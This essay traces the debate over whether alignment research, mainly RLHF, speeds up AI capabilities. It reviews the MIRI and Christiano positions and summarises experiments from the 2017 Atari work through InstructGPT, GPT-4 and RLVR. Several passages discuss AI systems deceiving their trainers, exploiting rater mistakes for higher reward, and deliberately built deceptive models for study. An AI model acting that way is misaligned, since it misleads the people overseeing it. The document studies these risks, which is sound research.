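Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, reviewed the field's main proposals. The hard bits were mainly the "sharp left turn", his name for a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. He compared this to human evolution, in which natural selection favored having offspring but humans still invented contraception. He thought that most newcomers to the field worked on problems unrelated to this one and, at worst, ended up "doing capabilities work with a thin veneer of alignment research".

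MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster that Yudkowsky first published in June 2022, explains why tests on safe systems might not help. Researchers can learn a great deal from weak systems, but they have to succeed on the first attempt with a system strong enough to kill everyone. Some problems may not appear until then, such as an AI behaving well to deceive its programmers. Yudkowsky suggested that if we know nothing else, we should guess that about half of all problems will first appear after this one. The same reasoning gives experimenters some hope, because if deception appears in systems too weak to be dangerous, about half of the problems should appear at least as early.

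Yudkowsky separately objected to human feedback on the grounds that people who rate an AI's behaviour make regular, predictable mistakes, and a system that learns to predict their ratings perfectly will learn the mistakes too. If it is powerful enough, it can get higher ratings by exploiting those mistakes than by doing what people want. Christiano also expected plain RLHF to run into trouble for reasons like this, so he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether working on it was a good way to find remedies for its faults.

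Soares's review contains an example of safety work that also removes an obstacle to a product. Most of its dialogues are imaginary, but one draws on real correspondence with Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who were starting to sell alignment to companies as a service. An image classifier meant to recognise collapsed lungs may learn to detect chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment and which are easier to see. Armstrong and Gorman wanted a classifier that detects when its training images fit both explanations and prompts a person to choose the intended one. Companies would pay for this, and Armstrong planned to extend the method step by step to more powerful systems.

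Soares called asking for clarification a fine simple tool and was happy for people to try it, but he could not see how it would help with the sharp left turn. Bensinger thought the project would take effort away from the real problem, and that people might wrongly conclude that alignment was going well. Neither argued that the project would speed up AI. Armstrong replied that, after many years in the area, he no longer expected the key insights to come from philosophy or mathematics. He now thought practical experiments were necessary, and said they had already improved his theoretical understanding. His change of mind is some evidence that experiments can help conceptual work, though he was also describing his own company's plans.

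Soares thought some empirical work was relevant. He strongly supported interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, although part of him expected people to use it to improve capabilities long before it became good enough to address the problems he feared.

#### Do safety experiments bring dangerous AI closer?

In an online discussion with invited guests in September 2021, Yudkowsky described the time left before general AI as a common resource that researchers burn to advance their careers. He said researchers used up the least time by keeping a result inside their lab, and progressively more by demonstrating it publicly, publishing a paper, releasing the code and releasing the trained model. Each step also brought them more prestige. He wanted DeepMind and other labs to let researchers keep discoveries private and still earn promotion. He also had some machine-learning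 experiments in mind, but he would run them only with trusted people who would not publish.

Bensinger and Soares (2022), in *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, extended the point to everyone in the field, arguing that a researcher who chooses not to shorten timelines helps the world even if nobody else does the same. They thought that OpenAI's capabilities work, and its habit of sharing that work, outweighed everything else it did, making its overall effect "robustly negative". They said the same of DeepMind, Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory. But these arguments concern capabilities research, so applying them to a safety team also requires showing that the team's experiments added significantly to what the rest of the lab was doing.

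Readers of *A note about differential technological development* challenged Soares on this. One argued that the date of general AI depends almost entirely on scaling, and doubted that research on interpretability or on how systems behave in unfamiliar situations would change it much. Another asked whether building an unaligned AI also includes slow steps that extra people cannot speed up. If it does, only research on those steps brings AI closer, and a safety team that adds to capabilities work that is easily divided among people might hardly change the date. This reader suspected Soares would say that few slow steps remained, which would itself be a substantial claim about AI.

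Soares partly agreed that ordinary research has little counterfactual effect, writing in a footnote that someone else will probably have the same mainstream idea a few months or years later. He thought stranger research was less likely to shorten timelines, but could shorten them by a lot if it did. He advised people doing either kind of research to be careful about what they published. On this view, mathematical theory is not clearly safer than experiments.

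Soares was nevertheless more comfortable with theory. He argued that theorists contribute more to the slow part of alignment and do not publish record-breaking results. Mainstream researchers also pay them little attention, so a dangerous idea would be less likely to spread. And if theory went so unexpectedly well that it boosted capabilities, he thought it would probably bring a lot of alignment progress too. This last reason resembles the defence he rejected when experimenters used it. He would say that theorists make the kind of alignment progress that cannot wait, but this again assumes that conceptual work is what the field lacks.

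In another discussion of Soares's argument, a machine-learning practitioner wrote that if one bright doctoral student stayed out of the field, AI would arrive at about the same time, and the student would learn much less. Someone replied that one student is also very unlikely to solve alignment, so the comparison is between a tiny harm and a tiny benefit. This is the right comparison, and it applies to theorists as much as to experimenters. The practitioner also imagined that a fifth of capabilities researchers were worried about safety and all left for alignment. The practitioner guessed that progress would slow by perhaps 5 to 10%. But the researchers who stayed would be those who took the danger least seriously, and they would be in charge when it arrived.

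#### What would the extra time be for?

Even if experiments leave less time for alignment research, the loss matters only if someone would have used that time well. Soares estimated in July 2022 that, at the pace of the previous decade, researchers doing work like MIRI's would need about a century to understand minds well enough to align them. He hoped that early breakthroughs might lead to quicker ones, or that 50 people might succeed where three to six had not. Without such an improvement, a few extra weeks would hardly help a programme that needed a century, so his estimate supports hiring more theorists more than it supports stopping experiments.

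Yudkowsky had doubts about delay too. In the September 2021 discussion, someone asked about slowing research by making the public afraid of it, and Yudkowsky asked what a delay of three months, or even two years, would achieve if everybody died at the end. He still thought time was worth having in case of an unexpected breakthrough in alignment, because even a breakthrough would take a while to put into practice.

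MIRI's leaders recommended something milder than the four-step argument suggests. Bensinger and Soares wrote that the field should do experiments with machine-learning systems, "not just abstract theory". They saw no need to build stronger systems, because researchers already had plenty that they did not understand. By this standard, studying how an existing model works is fine, while developing a better way to train models is harder to justify. RLHF is a training method that makes models more useful, so the objection applies to it but not to most interpretability research.

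Other critics have reached a similar conclusion without relying on slow conceptual work. Nielsen (2025), a scientist at the Astera Institute, argued that much alignment research, even when well intended, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He worried less about an AI escaping control than about the power it would give people and the dangerous technologies it would make easier to obtain. Progress on alignment would not remove that danger, and obedient systems might make it worse. Christiano's defence of RLHF does not address this objection, because it defends the method as a step towards AI that does what people want.

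### The case for building RLHF

Christiano explained in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that since 2015 he had thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was for people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, to judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to do what they rated highly. He expected a plain version of this to run into difficulties and perhaps fail completely, because people cannot easily judge the consequences of complicated actions, and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. But before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to had not got as far as these problems, because they assumed that human judgements were too expensive to train on. Christiano wanted to remove that obstacle so that people would start working on the deeper problems.

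Christiano argued that researchers find it hard to work productively on advanced problems until someone has built the basic solution. If nobody has tried RLHF, a researcher who says that it would not fix some speculative failure will persuade few people, especially while AI systems still misbehave in many ordinary ways. Once the method exists, others can check which of the predicted failures happen. Christiano thought it was very uncertain which ones would, and that the safety community took weak arguments too seriously. A working method also helps people decide what to study next. In his opinion, much of the earlier alignment research was necessary only if RLHF needed an impossible number of human judgements. When it turned out not to, researchers could study its real weaknesses.

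Several later proposals use the same parts. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which made the better case. In recursive reward modelling, people judge an AI's work with the help of AI assistants trained in a similar way on easier tasks. Both methods need a way to train a system on a limited supply of expensive human judgements, which RLHF provides. Christiano thought these methods might align systems somewhat more capable than people.

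The other benefit of experiments was engineering skill. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated to work, even some that were not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters. In Christiano's experience, people can build complicated things in small steps, and most of the difficulties shrink with practice. He feared that the safety community would otherwise avoid every problem whose solution would make AI useful, and perhaps engineering altogether. This argument has force even for someone who accepts MIRI's view of alignment, because if theorists found the right concepts, somebody would still have to build a system that used them.

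His own team's history gives this case some support. In 2017 Christiano planned to apply RLHF to language models by mid-2018 and to have a first prototype of a more ambitious method by about the end of that year. Both took about two and a half times as long as he expected, but after finishing RLHF the team did move on to harder problems, studying tasks on which people needed help from AI. His account cannot show how far the team would have got without RLHF, or with an experimental version that was less attractive to companies.

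Christiano also answered the objection that RLHF hides problems by training systems to avoid only the behaviour that looks bad. He wrote that researchers can still study models trained without it, or train a model on a weak overseer's judgements and have a stronger overseer look for what the weak one missed. Without RLHF, he argued, companies would cover up the same faults with other quick fixes. He thought RLHF had sped up AI only slightly, and that some of the delay from avoiding it would have led to faster and more sudden progress later.

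Christiano also thought it unwise in principle to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes would hurt more and the public would resist new ones. He allowed that the tactic might make sense for someone whose goal was lower taxes. The comparison will not persuade someone who expects powerful AI to kill everyone, because that person wants less AI development, not only fewer side effects from it.

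The dispute depends mainly on whether Christiano's whole approach can work. He agreed that if it could not, this would be "a pretty powerful argument against RLHF", because most of the benefits he claimed would not be real. He did not think the theorists had shown this. Nearly all the difficulties they describe arise in systems above human level, and nobody knows how far above. He thought their arguments could justify a 50% chance, but not a 90% chance, that AI systems would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures. He also thought that researchers might find fundamental improvements to RLHF. Anyone who agrees with him on these points has good reason to want the method built early, whereas on Yudkowsky's view it is commercially useful but a dead end for safety.

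#### Cotra's three reasons

In mid-2022 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems trained on human feedback would probably end up taking power from people unless their developers took specific countermeasures. A reader asked why people concerned about safety had worked on RLHF, since some critics said that it taught shallow preferences, left room for deception and so led towards more dangerous capabilities. The question came some months before ChatGPT, so at least some people had linked RLHF to dangerous progress before its commercial success was obvious. Cotra replied that many of the researchers, including Christiano, agreed with her that human feedback alone would probably lead to disaster, and she gave three reasons why they had worked on it anyway.

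- Labs might otherwise rely on automatic scores, such as success at predicting the next word, winning games or proving theorems, and hope that a clever enough system would learn to be helpful by itself. Safety researchers wanted to move the labs' habits towards human judgement.
- Researchers need human feedback to work fairly well before they can test debate, recursive reward modelling and other methods that build on it.
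- Human feedback is a realistic standard of comparison. A new alignment method is worth adopting only if it does better than the obvious one.

The need to test other methods is also part of Christiano's case. The hope of changing the labs' habits is a new argument, and it depends heavily on what companies would have done otherwise. If they were about to adopt human feedback because customers liked the results, safety researchers did little good or harm by promoting it. If companies were likely to ignore it for years, the researchers may have improved how labs train AI, but they also gave the labs a useful product technique sooner.

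Cotra did not think these reasons justified unlimited work on RLHF. By 2022 she thought safety researchers should not spend much more time refining plain human feedback, for example by making it work with fewer judgements, and should move on to methods that went beyond it. Some of the earlier refinement may also have been unnecessary. Christiano recalled that his team polished its language-model results until they seemed ready for use in products, and that some members then began to apply them. Researchers could probably have had a test bed for debate and a baseline for comparison without going that far. The best argument for the extra work is Christiano's point about engineering skill, which people gain partly by making a method reliable.

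### Producing failures on purpose

One future project Christiano favoured was creating "in vitro" examples of catastrophic failures. Researchers would deliberately build a system that deceived or turned against its overseers on a small scale, so that they could study how this happens. The idea is comparable to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists alter a virus, for example to make it spread more easily, to learn which natural strains to worry about. Critics of gain-of-function research say that a laboratory escape could cause the kind of pandemic the research was meant to prevent.

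The comparison with virology is weaker when the AI systems are small. A virologist who makes a virus more contagious adds the ability that makes it dangerous, whereas a researcher who trains a modest language model to deceive people gives it few new capabilities, and the model does not spread by itself. The comparison is closer if the failure appears only in very capable systems, because then somebody has to build one, or if a published paper teaches other people how to produce the harmful behaviour. In both cases the remedy is much the same as in virology, which is to use the weakest system that will answer the question and to think before publishing the method.

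In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky accepted that researchers who correctly foresaw a problem could try to produce it early and observe it. But he argued that for this to save anyone, they would have to foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them faithfully and find solutions that still worked in far more powerful systems. He thought this sounded "possibly kinda hard", and expected a fix learned in a toy setting to break inside a superintelligence. These conditions are reasonable for a complete solution, but an experiment can be worth doing for less, for instance if it reveals a fault that the developers of a common training method had not noticed.

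### What came of the closed research

In December 2020 MIRI reported that its closed research programme had largely failed, and that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it the organisation's main work. In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher outside MIRI, wrote in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* that MIRI now aimed to stop research on general AI entirely, while knowing that this would probably not work.

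The failure weakens the case against experiments, because one of the main groups hoping to use the extra time had tried for about three years and found nothing its leaders wanted to continue. Even so, alignment may still need new concepts. Soares concluded that too few people were working on the hard problems, and one small group's lack of success is consistent with that. MIRI's turn to policy offers a different reason to value delay, since governments might use the time to halt AI research. The group's research stayed private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the secrecy did any good. They do not know whether the results would have resembled interval arithmetic, which was safe to share, or probability theory, which might not have been.

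## Experiments on whether human feedback made models more useful

Amodei and Christiano expected RLHF to make AI systems more useful, and their critics objected because they expected the same. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic published experiments that show how large the effect was. People strongly preferred answers from language models trained with RLHF, but the largest of these models did about as well as before, or slightly better, on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The effect on timelines depends on how much AI progress responds to what people will pay for.

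### How the algorithm works

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Researchers often then train it on demonstrations, which are good answers written by people. In the next stage, RLHF, people choose between the model's answers to the same prompt. The reward model is usually a modified copy of the language model that outputs a single number. RLHF training also penalizes the language model for drifting away from the original model.

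The reward model relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The probability that A wins depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it is 73%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

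Training the reward model means reducing its loss, a measure of how badly it predicted people's choices:

loss = −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A, as predicted, and 1.31 if the person picks B. The surprising choice also changes the two scores almost three times as much as the expected one. Over thousands of choices, the scores settle at values that predict people's preferences fairly well.

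The language model then trains to maximise this quantity:

total reward = r(answer) − β × log(new probability of the answer / original probability)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model has learned only from answers like those the original model gives, so its scores for very different answers are unreliable. Without the penalty, the language model might learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

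Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with the scores above, and the original model gives the better one 10% of the time. The table shows where training would ideally end with a strong penalty and with a weak one.

| Answer | Score | Original model | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10% | 23% | 94% |
| B | 1 | 90% | 77% | 6% |

The weak penalty subtracts 0.45 from A's score of 2 because A has become much more common, and adds 0.55 to B's score of 1 because B has become rarer. Both total rewards are now 1.55, so the model gains nothing by shifting further.

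*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. An answer that the original model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. In this ideal case, RLHF makes good answers more common but cannot create new ones. Real networks carry over what they learn from one prompt to another, so only experiments can show whether RLHF adds abilities in practice.

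### Games and simulated robots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the joint paper by OpenAI and DeepMind, tested the method on Atari video games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. The algorithm did not yet include a penalty for drifting. As a baseline, the researchers trained systems by ordinary reinforcement learning on the task's true score, which the RLHF systems were not given.

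On eight robot tasks, 700 human choices were enough for RLHF to nearly match a baseline trained on the true score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 choices each, were mixed. In Qbert, RLHF never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, it beat the baseline. A system rarely overtakes another car by luck, so the baseline had little to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

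These tests measured whether human choices could replace a score, so matching the baseline counted as success. Other tests had no score to replace. The researchers used 900 choices, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, and 800 to teach another robot to run on one leg. They wrote in the introduction that overcoming the need for a well-specified reward would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL", and they also presented the method there as a step towards aligned AI.

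As Christiano had hoped, the experiment also dispelled the belief that human judgements cost too much. People judged less than 1% of the system's behaviour. A typical Atari run used about $25 of computing and, at the US minimum wage, about $36 of labour. But people had to keep giving judgements throughout training. When the researchers collected them all at the start, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

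Other researchers had been training systems on human ratings and rankings for years, but on simpler tasks. The 2017 paper's main contribution was to make this work with modern neural networks. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined human choices with recordings of people playing. The resulting system beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and outplayed humans in two, again without seeing the score.

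### Summaries that people liked

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text, using a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The model continued passages from books, and people chose the happiest of four continuations in one task and the most vividly descriptive in another. After 5,000 choices, people preferred the fine-tuned model's happy continuations to the original's 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86% of the time. Another 15,000 choices made no clear difference. The model had probably learned to write cheerful prose in pre-training and only needed to learn that people wanted it, since so few examples could hardly have taught it the ability itself.

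Summarising was harder. After training on about 60,000 human choices, the model produced summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 96% of the time for posts on the website Reddit and 84% of the time for news articles. But they liked the output of a program that copied out the first three sentences even better. The model had also learned to copy, taking whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, so the high preference rates did not show that it was doing much summarising. Copying kept the summaries accurate. Of 30 news summaries, 29 made only claims that the article supported, compared with 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. The researchers suspected that their contractors had been checking for copied sentences because this was quick.

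Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix this by working more closely with the contractors. The researchers gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and collected judgements in large batches that the researchers could check. Contractors then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The team collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The baseline models had learned to imitate the summaries Reddit users wrote for their own posts.

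People preferred summaries from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a baseline model ten times as large. One reason is that imitation gives equal weight to good and bad examples, and many Reddit users summarise poorly. A model trained on people's choices can learn to write better summaries than the average author. The RLHF models also wrote longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of RLHF's lead over imitation among models with 6.7 billion parameters. After adjusting for length, people still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

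The Reddit model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model trained specifically on news. This was better evidence of a general improvement than Ziegler and colleagues had found, though it was still limited to summarisation.

By then more than one group was using the method. Ziegler and colleagues noted that Böhm and others had independently trained a summariser on human evaluations in 2019. OpenAI used larger models and more tasks, but rivals may not have been many years behind.

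### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to requests that OpenAI's customers typed into its language models, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so there were many more comparisons than prompts.

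Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. This comparison overstates what RLHF contributed, because InstructGPT had also learned from demonstrations and a skilled user could get more out of GPT-3. InstructGPT's share fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt began with a few examples of good answers. InstructGPT also won about 73% of comparisons against a 175-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations alone, so the reinforcement learning itself made a substantial difference to human preferences.

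Contractors valued InstructGPT in large part because it attempted what they asked for. The small InstructGPT model had not learned more about the world than the large GPT-3 model. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and it often treated an instruction as text to continue. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with more story assignments, while the large InstructGPT model wrote the story. The researchers noted that GPT-3 could do such tasks if the user worded the prompt carefully.

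RLHF lowered scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French into English. The researchers reduced the losses by adding ordinary next-word prediction to the reinforcement learning, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on some tests. They called such losses an "alignment tax" and wanted it to be low, because a high tax would give developers a reason to use unaligned models. InstructGPT was more accurate than GPT-3 when the user supplied the source material, an improvement that would matter to almost any user. It invented information in 21% of such answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

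Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion calculations a second.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model. To a defender of RLHF, this meant that companies would adopt alignment methods willingly. A critic could reply that a safety team had made a language model far more attractive with less than 2% of the computing used to build it.

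### What happened to ability

Anthropic ran the most detailed early test of how the effect depends on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Some picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so that the reward model would learn to score such replies lower. Most of the results are based on about 140,000 of these choices.

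The researchers compared each model with its own original version on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. RLHF made the small models considerably worse. It improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompt contained no examples, but made little difference to them when the prompt included a few solved questions, apparently because these had already shown the original model what to do. The small models' losses may be partly an artefact, because nearly all the conversations had involved 52-billion-parameter models and so resembled the large models' writing more than the small models'.

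RLHF also raised the 52-billion-parameter model's score on a test of writing short Python programs, although the human feedback had involved hardly any code. The gain held when each model had 100 attempts at a problem, so it did not come only from making the model repeat its most likely solution. But the gain was modest, and the original model scored slightly higher than the RLHF model when its prompt contained a couple of examples of code.

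Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF was teaching the model new skills or concentrating it on some of its existing abilities, and acknowledged that the question might be ill-defined. They found that, for much of training, the reward rose in a simple mathematical relation to how far the model had moved from the original. This resembled what happens when a model writes many answers and a person keeps only the best. The resemblance supports but does not prove the view that RLHF mainly selects among existing behaviours.

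OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's exam performance before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI gave both versions the multiple-choice sections of exams written for people, including school and university entrance exams. The model averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams rose or fell, but OpenAI concluded that the model's exam performance came mainly from pre-training and that RLHF did not significantly affect it.

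This is good evidence that RLHF added little knowledge, but the test also supplied much of what RLHF provides, because each prompt included solved questions with explanations that showed the original model how to respond. The two versions would have differed much more for an ordinary user who typed in only a question. Multiple-choice questions are also short, so they do not test whether RLHF helps a model follow a complicated instruction over many steps, as it must when it works on a task by itself for hours. OpenAI did not compare the two versions on written answers, and a fair comparison would have been hard because the original model does not reliably stay on task.

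### Preference, ability and commercial usefulness

These experiments concern three quantities that are easy to confuse. Human preference is how often people choose one model's output over another's. Benchmark ability is how many problems a model can solve when the tester gives it all reasonable help. Commercial usefulness is how much customers gain from a model, and therefore what they will pay for it.

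Human preference is easier to measure than ability or commercial usefulness, but it is also easier to misread. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors preferred copied sentences, and Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often chose replies with broken web links. For AI timelines, preference matters only as a clue to ability or commercial usefulness.

How soon powerful AI arrives depends directly on what models are able to do. On that measure, the experiments from 2022 and 2023 count against the claim that RLHF brought it much closer. The large models gained little from RLHF that a well-designed prompt could not also provide. Where RLHF did help, part of the gain would have come from training on demonstrations alone, a simpler method that needs no reward model.

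Commercial usefulness affects timelines indirectly, because revenue pays for larger models and attracts investors and staff. The critics' case depends mostly on this indirect effect, but there is little laboratory evidence about it. Ouyang and colleagues came closest to measuring commercial usefulness by testing their models on real customers' requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of those requests, while the classification and question-answering tasks common in academic tests made up only about 18%. A model could therefore become much more useful to customers without improving on academic tests. But contractors judged the outputs without knowing why a customer had made the request, and the study did not measure sales. Better evidence would have to come from products, such as OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, only one of which was trained with reinforcement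 learning, or ChatGPT.

A model's ability and usefulness are not fully separate. A model that solves a problem only when an expert words the prompt helps few people, but one that solves it for anyone who asks can also help engineers and scientists, including those who work on AI. Greater reliability could therefore speed up research even if the model could solve no new problems under ideal conditions.

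### Training on answers that a program can check

The results for InstructGPT and GPT-4 predate the large improvements in mathematics and programming that AI laboratories began to get from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in late 2024 and 2025. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) explains that this method replaces RLHF's reward model with a program that checks the answer. The program may compare a number with the known solution to a mathematics problem or run code against a set of tests, so no person has to choose between outputs.

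*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the dominant way to build models that reason or act on their own, and treats preference training as the way to make them helpful and safe. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, which learned from automatic rewards to work through problems at length, without human preference data. If this is right, preference training, which came from safety research, is not the method that now does most to extend what models can do.

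RLVR has not made RLHF obsolete. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends checkable rewards wherever they are available, because a program needs almost no resources to run and is harder to exploit than a reward model. But no program can check whether an answer is helpful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, calls the two methods complementary for the same reason.

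#### Does RLVR create new abilities?

Researchers have asked the same question about RLVR that Bai and colleagues asked about RLHF. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR by giving each model many attempts at the same problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This can reveal abilities that a single attempt misses. For example, a model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts will almost certainly fail on the first one, but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts.

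With one attempt per problem, the models trained with RLVR did better, in some cases by nearly 30%. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the original models' working on some of the hardest problems they had solved, they found at least one sound solution for most of them. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had slightly reduced the range of problems they could solve. Training on the outputs of a stronger model did add new ways of reasoning.

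They tested open models of modest size in early 2025, and said that longer training or better methods might give a different result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports one such method. The method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Scores rose whether the model had one attempt at each problem or 256. Because the teacher supplied some of the new reasoning, the result does not show that reinforcement learning alone can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

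In a small recent experiment, nearly all of a model's improvement came from training on worked examples. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 artificial problems in diagnosing failed AI training runs. In a pilot, training on 1,200 worked examples raised a model's score on the hard problems from about 0.31 to 0.785. In the main experiment, adding reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) after such training produced no detectable improvement on familiar types of problem and a gain of 0.33 percentage points on unfamiliar ones. The reinforcement learning lasted only 60 steps, so the result is weak evidence about the far longer runs at frontier labs.

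The findings on RLVR weaken the defence that RLHF did not advance capabilities because it only drew out what a model could already do. By Yue and colleagues' test, the same was largely true of RLVR, yet a model that solves hard problems at the first attempt instead of the fiftieth is plainly more capable in practice. The better defence is that RLHF barely changed GPT-4's exam accuracy, even when the model gave only one answer per question.

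#### How much RLVR owes to RLHF

In both methods, a language model writes answers, the answers are scored, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers who had learned to do this reliably with human preferences had a head start when they turned to checkable problems. That head start would be a capabilities externality, and comparing a model before and after RLHF could not detect it.

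The size of the head start is hard to judge, because reinforcement learning on text with automatic scores is older than RLHF for language models. Ziegler and colleagues cited work from 2015 onwards that used it to train translation and summarising systems, and their penalty for drifting from the original model came from earlier research on dialogue. The idea of rewarding a language model for answers that a program can check could have arisen without safety research, although OpenAI's years of practice with RLHF may have made it easier to carry out.

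Researchers have also begun to combine the methods. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) ranks a model's answers by whether they are correct, then uses learned preferences to break ties. This worked better than the standard methods it was compared with. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes training a model on the preferences that a community reveals through its ordinary behaviour, to improve the model's scientific judgement, an ability that no program can check. If preference training widely succeeds at improving such abilities, the finding that it mostly changes a model's manner will hold for the assistants of 2022 and 2023 but not for their successors.

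## Scaling models for safety's sake, from GPT-2 to Anthropic

Training a language model on human preferences is only worthwhile if the model can already write something worth judging, and in mid-2017 OpenAI had no such model. Alec Radford, a researcher there, helped Christiano build a prototype with an older type of network, but Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that it did not look promising enough to scale up. OpenAI's safety researchers therefore had their own reason to want stronger language models. Over the next three years, some of them helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several then left to found Anthropic.

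### A model strong enough to talk to

GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". A transformer is a type of network that Google researchers introduced in June 2017 for translating between languages. Radford trained one to predict the next word in a large collection of books, and OpenAI released the result, later known as GPT-1, in June 2018.

According to the journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), Amodei wanted to take human feedback beyond simulated robots doing backflips, but GPT-1 was too limited. He told Hao in 2019, "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with". He wanted it to be strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. Radford collected a larger and more varied set of text, Hao writes, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained bigger and bigger models on it. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters,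 was GPT-2.

Christiano's account fits this one but is more modest, since he does not claim that OpenAI built GPT-2 for RLHF. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, started a larger team in 2018 to train language models on human feedback. The team had to build a lot of infrastructure for scaling and running language models, because Christiano and his colleagues were working in parallel with GPT-2 and could not wait for a finished system. The two accounts support the view that safety was one real motive among several.

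The safety motive explains GPT-2 better than it explains GPT-3. The results of Ziegler and colleagues and of the smallest InstructGPT model showed that a model no bigger than GPT-2 was enough to test whether human feedback could improve a language model. Researchers had better reasons to want a larger model for methods such as debate, in which the AI has to argue competently. They could also have drawn the wrong conclusion from small models alone, since Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered the test scores of small models but not of large ones.

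### The scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained many models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, which in this case means how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computing power. For computing power, with the other two chosen well, the curve was roughly:

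loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

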